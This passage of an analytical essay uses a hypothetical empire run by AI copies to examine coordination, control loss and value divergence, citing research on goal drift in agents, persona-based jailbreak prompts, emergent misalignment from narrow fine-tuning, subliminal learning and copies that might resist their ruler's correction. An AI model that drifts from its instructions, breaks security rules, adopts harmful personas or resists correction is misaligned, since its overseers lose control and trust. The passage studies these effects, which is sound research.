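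The philosopher David Lewis would have defected even against a perfect replica of himself. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he argued that the prisoner's dilemma is the same as Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take or leave a visible thousand dollars, and also receives a million if a reliable predictor expected him to leave the thousand. The person's choice cannot affect the prediction. Lewis reasoned that the other prisoner plays the part of the predictor, since a good way to predict someone is to watch a replica of him face the same choice.

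Some people would choose by asking what they should expect to happen given each choice. Let *p* be the probability that the southern copy does the same as the northern one, whichever choice the northern one makes. The northern copy's expected holdings are then:

$$\text{hold back: } 100p + 50(1-p) \qquad \text{seize: } 80p + 130(1-p)$$

Holding back does better only if *p* is above 0.8. In Lewis's general formula the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the gain from defecting divided by what the other player's choice is worth, here 30/50. In his version with a thousand and a million dollars, the threshold is 0.5005, so even a very poor replica would be good enough.

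Lewis rejected this way of choosing. He accepted that people who hold back will probably find that their like-minded partners did too. But he argued that a prisoner's choice doesn't affect whether his partner betrays him, so he is always better off defecting. This argument follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. The northern copy's restraint is evidence that the southern copy has held back, but doesn't cause it to.

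Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thought that Lewis drew the wrong conclusion from his own discussion of replicas. Leslie imagined a perfectly symmetrical universe in which he has an exact double. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double's stone kills another. He doesn't cause the second death, but he can ensure it by throwing. He called this "quasi-causation" and thought it was as good as causation for getting things done. On his view, the argument for defecting wrongly treats the two choices as unrelated.

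Leslie has the stronger argument for exact twins in exactly the same situation. If both copies are deterministic and receive identical inputs, the 130/50 outcome cannot happen, so it would be odd for a copy to attack in the hope of it. A causal decision theorist will answer that attacking still gains 30 units, whatever the other copy has decided. Whoever is right, the ruler needs to know how his officials actually reason. Copies that all accept Lewis's argument will attack each other, and since the method of reasoning is copied with the weights, he cannot expect the official in one province to be wiser than the official in the next. Researchers can test how copies reason by having instances of one model play such games with each other.

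### When the copies' situations differ

Two governors are never in exactly the same situation. They read different reports, and large AI models usually generate text partly at random, so even the same report can lead to different answers. Leslie recognised that small differences can grow quickly. He noted that a spectator's gravitational pull would soon affect the paths of balls on a frictionless billiard table, and that a computer replica would have to model a person's surroundings in immense detail.

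Leslie thought that even an imperfect replica could justify cooperation. With a million minutes of freedom at stake against a thousand, he would cooperate with one that matched him 92 percent of the time, or even 51 percent. Cooperation between provinces requires a closer match. At 92 percent, a governor who reasons like Leslie expects 96 units from holding back and 84 from seizing. At 75 percent, it expects 87.5 from holding back and 92.5 from seizing, so it seizes.

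Unequal power is a bigger problem. If only the northern governor has an army, the southern one cannot seize anything, however similar its reasoning is. The possible outcomes are then 100/100 and 130/50, and a selfish northern copy will choose 130/50. Before learning its province, it might have preferred a rule against seizing, because an equal chance of 130 or 50 is worth only 90 on average. But once it knows it has the army, it needs a reason to keep following the rule. A copy that wants the largest total would not seize anything even without the rule, because 200 is more than 180.

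Cooperation based on similar reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for a shared goal. It depends on the copies' decision theory, how closely their choices match, and what each can do to the other, and real postings would change all three.

### A shared goal or a shared commander

A designer could instead give every copy the goal that one commander's wishes be carried out. The governors would then leave each other alone unless ordered otherwise. If the commander told the northern governor to annex the south, the southern governor would cooperate in its own defeat. The copies would share a goal with one another but not with the commander, whose own goals could be entirely selfish.

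Whether identical programs share a goal depends on how the goal is worded. The goal "that the court's orders be carried out" is agent-neutral, meaning it is the same for every copy. The goal "that I please the court" could lead copies to claim credit for one another's work, and "obey my commander" refers to different people if the provinces have different commanders.

When an order is unclear, copies that share a full goal, such as the prosperity of the whole empire, behave differently from copies that defer to a commander. If the order is to keep the roads open and thousands of starving refugees are blocking one, a copy that defers asks what the commander wants, while a copy with the full goal can decide for itself and may see no need to ask. The deferring copy's willingness to ask is an advantage, and one reason why Forethought prefers a central interpreter for complicated goals.

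If the road to the capital is cut, the advantage shifts to a copy with the full goal, which can go on governing because it knows what the orders were meant to achieve. A copy that defers has to predict the commander's answer, follow its last instructions or wait. At the speed news travelled from Wuchang to Beijing in 1853, a governor would have waited more than two weeks for a reply. Forethought favours deference only as far as communication allows, and it is discussing interstellar distances. If the commander is software, the court could station a copy of it in every province, but these copies would receive different reports and might give different answers to the same question.

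Deference is most likely to fail when two people claim to be the commander. If the copies' goal is to obey whoever lawfully holds the throne, and one province hears only from the late emperor's son while another hears only from his brother, two obedient governors can go to war. Copies with the full goal might also back different claimants, but they would at least be arguing about which one would serve the empire better. A designer could prevent the split by telling the copies to obey whoever holds a secret key, but anyone who stole the key would command them all.

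Copies with the full goal would be harder to steal in this way, because they could refuse orders that plainly defeated it. But if their rightful ruler discovered that he had described the goal badly and tried to correct it, they might resist him as they would a usurper. Copies that deferred to him would accept the correction.

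## What a shared goal does not fix

Suppose a designer words the goal well enough that every copy in the service wants the whole empire to prosper, and no governor steals or attacks its neighbour. The service can still perform badly, because its members do not all know the same things.

Economists call such a group a team. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

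### Loyal governors with different information

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the idea in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). He chose to study teams first because they are a particularly simple kind of organisation. He and Radner developed the theory in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) explains what the theory added to earlier work. Economists had already argued that organisations decentralise because sending information takes resources, yet the procedures they designed still ended with the allocation a fully informed planner would have chosen. In team theory, what each member can find out is fixed, and the problem is to find how well the team can do with that information.

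Nobody knows the true state of the world, *z*, in advance, but the members agree on how likely each state is. Member *i* observes something about it, *y*ᵢ, and then makes a decision. Before any of this happens, the team picks a rule *d*ᵢ for each member, which fixes what that member will do for anything it might observe. The team chooses all the rules together, to maximise

$$E\big[\,u\big(d_1(y_1),\ d_2(y_2),\ \dots,\ d_n(y_n),\ z\big)\big]$$

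Here E is the average over possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The team has a single payoff, *u*, so no member gains by lying or shirking. But member 1's decision can depend only on *y*₁, even when knowing *y*₂ would help.

A small version of Arrow's example shows how this can go wrong. The northern province produces timber and the southern province produces iron. One load of each makes a ship worth 10, and a load that stays at home is worth 4. Each province independently has an equal chance of a good year, with 20 loads, or a bad year, with 10. Each governor must send its loads to the shipyard before hearing from the other.

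| Rule for both governors | Both years good | One good, one bad | Both years bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 200 | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| Send 10 loads | 180 | 140 | 100 | 140 |
| Send the smaller of the two supplies | 200 | 140 | 100 | 145 |

The last rule is the best, but the governors can follow it only if each knows both supplies. Otherwise, they should always send 10. A governor with 20 loads could send 10 more, but half the time the other province will have had a bad year and the extra loads will rot at the shipyard. So when both provinces have a good year, two perfectly loyal governors each keep 10 loads at home, and the empire ends up with 180 instead of 200. Arrow proves that, in general, the best rule for managers who don't know each other's supplies is to contribute all they have, up to a common ceiling.

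Governors that are copies of each other still lack each other's local information. The northern one can predict exactly which rule the southern one will follow, but it cannot work out from its own weights how much iron the southern miners dug up. A message with that figure would raise the average result from 140 to 145. If exchanging reports uses up more than that gain of 5, the governors do better without them.

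Team members sometimes do better with different information. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) discusses a result by the economist Jacques Crémer, who showed that giving all members the same information is better than giving them independent information exactly when their actions reinforce each other. For example, two armies that must attack on the same day should rely on the same scout, even a mediocre one. But two officials who both send grain to one city should have separate sources, because if both rely on the same false report of famine, both will send too much.

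*TeamGym* (2026) applies team theory to language models. It trains and tests groups of models that share one payoff but must use short messages to pass on what they learn from long documents. Limited attention can keep an agent from finding and reporting information the others need, even when that information is in a document it has open.

### Orders that pass through many hands

In a large organisation, most information goes through several people before it reaches whoever has to act on it. The economist Kenneth Boulding suggested in a lecture that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". Williamson (1967) modelled this problem, which he called control loss, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*.

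He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. In one chain, an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen redrawings. People who passed on stories often reversed the stories' conclusions, yet believed they had left out only minor details.

In the model, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 steps between the top and the bottom, so if *a* is the same at every step, the share of the ruler's intentions that survives is

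$$A = a^{\,n-1}$$

Seven levels have six steps between them, so if *a* is 0.9, 53 percent of what the ruler wanted gets done, and if it is 0.99, 94 percent does. If each superior has ten subordinates, a million people work at the bottom, and at 0.9 the ruler gets the useful work of about 531,000 of them. The loss also limits growth. At 0.9, each new level multiplies the wage bill by ten but useful output by only nine, so the wage cost per unit of output rises by 11 percent. At 0.99 it rises by 1 percent per level, and the organisation can grow much larger before another level stops paying for itself.

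Disobedience makes *a* smaller, but Williamson argued that some loss would remain "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant". Part of this loss comes from garbled messages and the rest from limited attention. A ruler who is already busy can add provinces only by knowing less about each one and giving each less detailed orders.

Loyal copies would remove the disobedience. Suppose that half of the 10 percent lost at each step comes from disobedience and half from missing or garbled information. With perfectly loyal officials, *a* rises to 0.95, and 74 percent of the ruler's intentions survive six steps, up from 53 percent. About a quarter are still lost because of the information problems.

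Software could remove much of the garbling too. An official can forward an order word for word, or the ruler can send it directly to all 1,500 counties at once. Copies of one model would also tend to interpret the order the same way, though differences in their contexts could still lead them to read it differently.

Reports going up the hierarchy are harder to protect. A ruler who can't read everything needs summaries, and whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter. A loyal official may leave out a fact that looks trivial from its position but would have changed the ruler's mind.

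Coordination also takes time. Patacconi's *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* models organisations that need to act fast but must also stop their employees from duplicating each other's work. When specialisation brings large gains, organisations under more time pressure tend to have flatter hierarchies, with more subordinates per manager. An empire of copies would also have to choose between acting quickly and first checking that two provinces have not sent relief to the same town.

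Critics have questioned whether control loss limits size at all. Calvo and Wellisz argued that it need not if employees can't tell when someone is watching them. That addresses shirking, which loyal copies would not do anyway. Marris and Mueller argued that good monitoring could keep errors from accumulating. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject this, arguing that no monitoring can make a copy of a message more faithful than the original. But errors can stop accumulating without any copy improving on the original. An official who receives the same order by three routes can compare the versions and restore the original wording. Comparing versions won't recover a fact that somebody left out of the original report.

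Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's own claim is more threatening to the idea of a permanent power. They simulated how the quality of communication in an organisation changes over time, and concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment. By "uncontrollable" they mean that its leaders know too little to diagnose what is wrong, and so cannot repair it. This can happen without anyone's goals changing. The conclusion assumes that every exchange garbles the message at least slightly, which is reasonable for people but much less so for software that can send exact text. It also gives no timescale, so a ruler could have fifty years or fifty million.

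### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011) criticised Shulman's argument that groups of emulations with shared aims would win out. He thought shared values would help emulations coordinate, "but perhaps not by much", and that even emulations with perfectly matched values could coordinate quite poorly.

His evidence was that successful systems share values mostly on a small scale. The parts of one animal's brain work together more closely than the members of its species do, and a team or a firm is more united than a nation. If values were easy to share and the benefits kept growing with size, much larger groups should already share them. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than human ones. He also warned that a service that keeps returning to one saved state gives up some of the gains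 from specialisation.

This is good evidence about animals and people, who can't copy their values, but weaker evidence about emulations, as Hanson partly recognised. He agreed that if many workers were copies of one intensively trained emulation, they would share values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. But he saw no reason to expect much more coordination from this on a larger scale.

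Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wanted more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its own costs. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other emulations, so extending those rights to copies of the same emulation would cost little.

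Contracts need honest courts, however, and a state that can't trust its officials can't assume its courts are honest. Trade also can't replace loyalty in every case. Shulman imagined a first strike in which the attacker destroys a rival power but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants. A superorganism might accept this because it replaces its members all the time, but it is hard to think of a contract that would persuade ordinary citizens to do so.

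Hanson did not list the other factors that make coordination difficult. Dai, who had argued that AGI would allow much larger firms, later asked him what these factors were and got no answer. Team theory and Williamson's model suggest at least two: agents with the same goal know different things, and messages between them lose detail or arrive late.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also objected to Dai that AGI might remove principal-agent problems but leave the problems that arise because agents have different information. Dai replied that much of what economists call asymmetric information is really a conflict of goals. For example, a monopolist can't charge each customer the most they would pay, because customers won't reveal that amount, so some sales that would benefit both sides never happen. Copies with the same goal could just ask each other. Dai thought the remaining difficulty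 of moving information between them was much smaller.

Shah had trouble in the large companies where he had worked because the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand easily, not because he wanted something different from the company. Dai suggested that a giant firm could run its divisions almost as separate companies, with a chief executive who intervened only when coordination offered an unusual gain. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting goals caused larger losses than problems with information did. That seems right for most human firms, but in a firm that had eliminated the conflict, problems with information would account for a larger share of the remaining losses.

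### Whether copies could pool what they know

A shared goal makes information easier to collect. The Qing court could not tell a greedy surcharge from an honest one, but it could have asked its magistrates if they had been loyal. Ui notes that more information is always better for a group with a common goal but can leave a group with conflicting goals worse off. A service of copies would therefore have good reason to share as much information as it had the capacity to send and read.

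The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for why this might still fail. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry will be making its return journey half empty. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the time they report it. Hayek concluded that whoever is on the spot should decide. His argument doesn't depend on anyone being selfish, so it applies to a loyal governor as much as to a corrupt one.

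In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI would weaken Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn more local knowledge into data that a headquarters can store and copy, by learning from sales records, sensors and recordings of experts at work. It can also process far more of that data than a human planner could.

Their model compares an organisation in which headquarters owns the assets with one in which *N* local managers do. Headquarters can process information about only *K* of the assets. Coordinating an asset from the centre multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the fraction of that value, before the multiplier, that a manager could realise without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

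$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 1,500 counties and an *α* of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only 150 of them is sure to do better only if coordination makes effort about 12 times as valuable. If it can follow all 1,500, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might also do better below them.

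Loyal copies would strengthen the case for centralisation further. In this model, local ownership has an advantage because managers put more effort into learning about their area when they stand to gain personally. A café manager who owns the ovens has more reason to find out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A loyal copy would find out without owning them. Hayek's original objection would remain only where the copy could not send what it had learned to headquarters in time and in a usable form.

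Some companies centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. But shops count their sales automatically, whereas a governor's sense that the local garrison is unhappy is harder to record.

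Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI systems learn common patterns more easily than rare ones and that no plan covers every situation in advance. They also note that signals take time to travel, which matters in combat, where milliseconds can count, and on Mars, where a rover has to act without waiting for Earth. They still expect transformative AI to bring much more centralisation. On Earth, delay would be a far smaller problem than it was for the Qing.

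Reading everything could remain a problem for longer. The models that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe could take in at most a couple of thousand pages at once. If each of 1,500 magistrates sent a ten-page report, the court would receive 15,000 pages. It could have the model search them for relevant passages, but it would first need some idea of what to look for. It could also divide the reports among many instances and have each pass on a summary, but summarizing would reintroduce the losses Williamson described.

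They also point out that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, when it is especially valuable to react quickly to local information. Those are also the times when an empire is most likely to collapse. A service of copies that ran everything from the capital might do well for decades and then react badly to its first serious crisis, unless its governors had the authority to act alone and practice in doing so.

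### Which causes of collapse loyal copies would remove

Premise 1 was that empires decayed largely because their officials and soldiers had goals of their own. One way to test this is to check it against Forethought's list of past causes of instability. The table splits two of those causes into parts, because loyal copies would affect each part differently.

| Cause | Example | Would loyal copies remove it? |
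|---|---|---|
| Foreign invasion | The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | No |
| Foreign example | Soviet party members who saw that people elsewhere were richer | Among officials, but not among subjects |
| Ageing and death | A new leader with different views | Among officials, but not for a human ruler |
| New technology and values | Printing and the spread of Protestantism | Among officials, if their goals hold, but not among subjects |
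| Rebellion that the army starts or allows | The Janissaries' overthrow of Osman II | Yes |
| Rebellion that a loyal army opposes | A mass uprising | Only if the state is far stronger than its people |

Loyal copies fully remove only one of the six causes. That cause was important, since elites deposed emperors so often in the late Tang. But we can't tell from the list how important it was compared with the others, because Forethought gives no figures for how often each cause brought down a state and does not claim that the list is complete. A weaker and safer version of Premise 1 is that disloyal agents destroyed some empires and left others too poor or too badly informed to deal with their remaining problems.

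Foreign intervention is the clearest example of a problem that a shared goal does not fix. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and more obedient officials would probably not have prevented the defeat. Forethought answers that a world government would have no foreigners to fear. That would remove the threat, but through the absence of rivals rather than a shared goal, and somebody would first have to establish such a government.

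Technology changes values partly by changing which groups prosper. Forethought's example is agriculture, which let people live in larger groups and so favoured groups that accepted hierarchy. Loyal officials could not stop a rival with more useful values from growing faster. Forethought argues that a coalition that already dominated the world and had as many aligned AI systems as it wanted could prevent such a rival from overtaking it.

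Honest officials might not make a popular uprising less likely either. In Sng's model, the ruler would raise taxes by whatever his officials stopped taking, so the peasants would be as close to revolt as before. He would have more money for soldiers, but if he overestimated how much the peasants would bear, his honest officials could collect enough to start a rebellion.

The rulers of Tokugawa Japan controlled their officials better than the Qing did. While the country was isolated, they also suppressed firearms almost completely, which suggests that a government with firm control at home can stop even a very useful technology. Then an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the government began to rearm. The shogunate fell fifteen years later, more than four decades before the Qing. Samurai from its own domains overthrew it, so disloyalty played a part, but the samurai of those domains had not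 managed to overthrow it in the generations before the fleet arrived.

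## How copies come to want different things

Every governor in the examples so far has kept the goal it started with. Suppose the court starts two instances with the same weights, sends one to collect taxes in a rich county and the other to hold a fort on the frontier, and leaves them there for several years. They will certainly come to act differently. It is harder to tell whether they will also come to want different things, which is called value divergence.

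The court could test whether two copies' goals have diverged by asking both whether to spend 1,000 taels on the county's granary or on the fort's walls. If a single copy gives different answers when asked twice, its behaviour varies, but its goals may not have changed. If the two copies disagree and then agree after reading each other's reports, they had different beliefs. If they still disagree when each knows everything the other knows, their goals have diverged, because they rank the outcomes differently.

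These differences can enter at several points. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random. The probability of a whole answer *y* is

$$p(y \mid \theta, c)$$

where θ stands for the weights and *c* for the context. Copies with the same θ can give different answers because of the random draw or because their contexts differ. Further training gives one of them a new θ.

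### Chance, information and orders

The random draw by itself changes only behaviour. Suppose that when a county floods, the model has a 90 percent chance of sending grain at once and a 10 percent chance of waiting for orders. If all 1,500 counties flood, about 150 magistrates will wait, although all 1,500 had the same inclination. An operator can remove this variation by having the program always pick the most probable token. Without that setting, a chance decision can influence later ones, because it stays in the instance's context.

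Copies that receive different information form different beliefs. The frontier copy has been reading about raiders and the tax copy about a failed harvest, so they may disagree about the 1,000 taels until they exchange reports.

A context can also change an AI agent's goal, because operators usually write the goal in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. The weights supply a general tendency to follow instructions, but copying the weights does not copy the instructions. If the court orders one official to maximise the county's revenue and the other to keep the fort fully supplied, two copies of the same model will have different goals. The court could avoid this by telling both to serve the prosperity of the whole empire. Even then, their experiences might pull them away from that goal, a process researchers call goal drift.

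### Agents that drift from their instructions

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal, though none directly told it to switch. The researchers compared its investments with those it made without such pressure. An agent that put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure got a drift score of 0.2. They tested four models, with 20 random variations of each setting.

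All four drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents supposed to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those supposed to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt, which called this the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

The drift came back when the prompt told the agents to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest ones it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. When the researchers asked the agents what their goal was after runs that combined this switch with outside pressure, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that departed from its instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

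The agents seem to have imitated their own past behavior. An agent drifted much less when the researchers replaced its record with an equally long message that repeated one token. When they filled the record with nonsense replies that appeared to come from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a tax collector whose files contain a hundred harsh assessments may stay harsh after the court has ordered leniency.

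Newer models drift less, but some continue the drift of an agent they take over from. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the portfolio and full record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a change of course.

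A government that replaces an official with a fresh copy but hands over the old files could pass on the old official's habits. How easily this happens depends on the job. In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from an agent that had drifted.

Orders can also conflict with values that training put into the weights. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave AI programmers a standing rule and 12 tasks, and added comments to the code that argued against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security checks, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. When the rule put security first, the model drifted little from it, even though the comments argued for speed. The same model stayed loyal in the trading simulation,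 so good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of good conduct in another.

Runs of the same model could also behave very differently. In the same test of speed against security, one of ten runs of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule at every step, and the other nine never did. The tasks came in a different order each time, so randomness in the model's outputs may not fully explain the difference.

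Suppose the court tells both officials to put speed ahead of caution. The frontier copy reads many complaints about soldiers who died because of hasty decisions and begins to ignore the order, while the tax copy, which reads no such complaints, obeys. The copies' goals have diverged if the court takes "goal" to mean the written order. But the copies have the same weights and might have reacted identically to the same complaints, so the values they learned in training may not have changed. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in a prompt, and clearing the context should undo this kind of drift. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may overstate how easily current models drift.

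### Roles and long conversations

Developers train most language models to behave like one character, a helpful assistant. A model can still play other characters, and it sometimes slips into one without anybody asking it to, which researchers call persona drift.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a model is to its ordinary assistant character, using activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it runs. The researchers recorded the activations of three models playing up to 275 characters, from lawyers to ghosts, and compared them with the activations of the ordinary assistant. The average difference gave them a scale with the assistant near one end. They then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects.

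The models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. A copy that collects taxes and mostly answers well-defined technical questions might therefore stay in character more easily than one that commands an army and spends its evenings with frightened soldiers.

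The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that persona drift is more a temporary state that the next message can end than a lasting change of character, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

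An assigned role can change behaviour far more. The researchers tried to get around the models' training with prompts that told them to play characters likely to help with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time with these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same requests without a role. The kind of character mattered as well as its distance from the assistant. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

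These tests measured what the models said, and a model that plays a demon doesn't necessarily have a demon's goals. But a ruler may not care about the distinction while an instance stays in the role. If the court tells one copy to be a ruthless commander and another to be a merciful magistrate, it should expect them to disagree about how to treat prisoners even when they have the same facts.

Contact between copies may not keep them steady either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B, a model now several generations old, talk to itself. It drifted significantly within eight rounds. As a remedy, Lu and colleagues tried keeping the activations from moving too far from the assistant's usual place on the scale. In the two models they tried it on, this cut harmful answers to the role prompts by nearly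 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

### Training copies for different jobs

If instructions and notes are not enough, the court might fine-tune one copy on tax cases and the other on military reports. Clearing their contexts would then no longer make them the same.

Training a model on a narrow subject can have unexpectedly broad effects. Betley and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and they called the result emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) summarises their findings in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After training on 6,000 examples, the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The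 broader effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a computer security course.

The model had apparently learned something about what kind of character would write such code, as well as how to write it. If the court trained its tax collector on the records of magistrates who stole, the copy might learn to be dishonest about much more than taxes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data had a similar effect, raising its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

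Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate after it, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

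A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. For example, if the rate of bad behavior rises from 20 to 60 percent, the score is 0.5.

Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models were not consistently safer. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which is only somewhat encouraging. The training method may have barely changed Qwen's weights, because it adjusted one important type of component in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Ministral's abilities also declined, which may explain some of its high score. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset and relied on other AI models to judge the answers.

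Their results also show how copies might diverge. Two fine-tuned models could have the same overall rate of misaligned answers on the eight standard questions and still misbehave in different ways. In 68 percent of such pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A tax copy and a frontier copy that had both been through bad training might therefore develop different faults.

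For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with proper answers instead of harmful ones. These models' scores stayed close to zero. The harm therefore probably came from the bad examples rather than from specialisation itself. A court with honest training records could do much to avoid it.

Nadaf investigated why the lesson spreads. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, so the model already contained something like a general representation of a reckless speaker before any harmful training. Blocking this part of the activations during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size had no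 effect. Adding it to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

This result comes from a single model. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security course in the model's own answers. After training on flawed code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the security course version. The claim that a model responds to the apparent intention behind its training data is therefore less well supported than the finding that the effects of narrow training can spread.

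This comes closer to value divergence than any other way copies can come to differ, because the change is in the weights and extends to subjects the training didn't cover. However, most of the tests score answers to questions, so they don't directly measure which outcomes a model would work to bring about.

### Traits that pass between related models

Training on each other's work could also make copies more alike. Cloud and colleagues discovered an odd form of this, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then name the cat, although none of the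 examples mentioned cats.

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student are copies of the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models, each with 160 million weights, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The table shows the share of students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student trained on ordinary numbers did, and how many percentage points that probability typically rose for those students.

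| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent.

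Some of the link also survives when copies have trained for different purposes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two variants of one model family, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The researchers took the change in activations associated with a trait in one variant and added it to the other. This still helped the second variant predict number sequences that reflected the trait, though less than its own version of the change did. If the court later trained the frontier copy on the tax copy's grain figures, the frontier copy might also pick up some of the tax copy's traits.

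It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect could depend on small details. One student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without a system prompt. In their experiments, the effect often appeared with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights of one of their small models, so the effect is probably fragile rather than just an artifact of LoRA.

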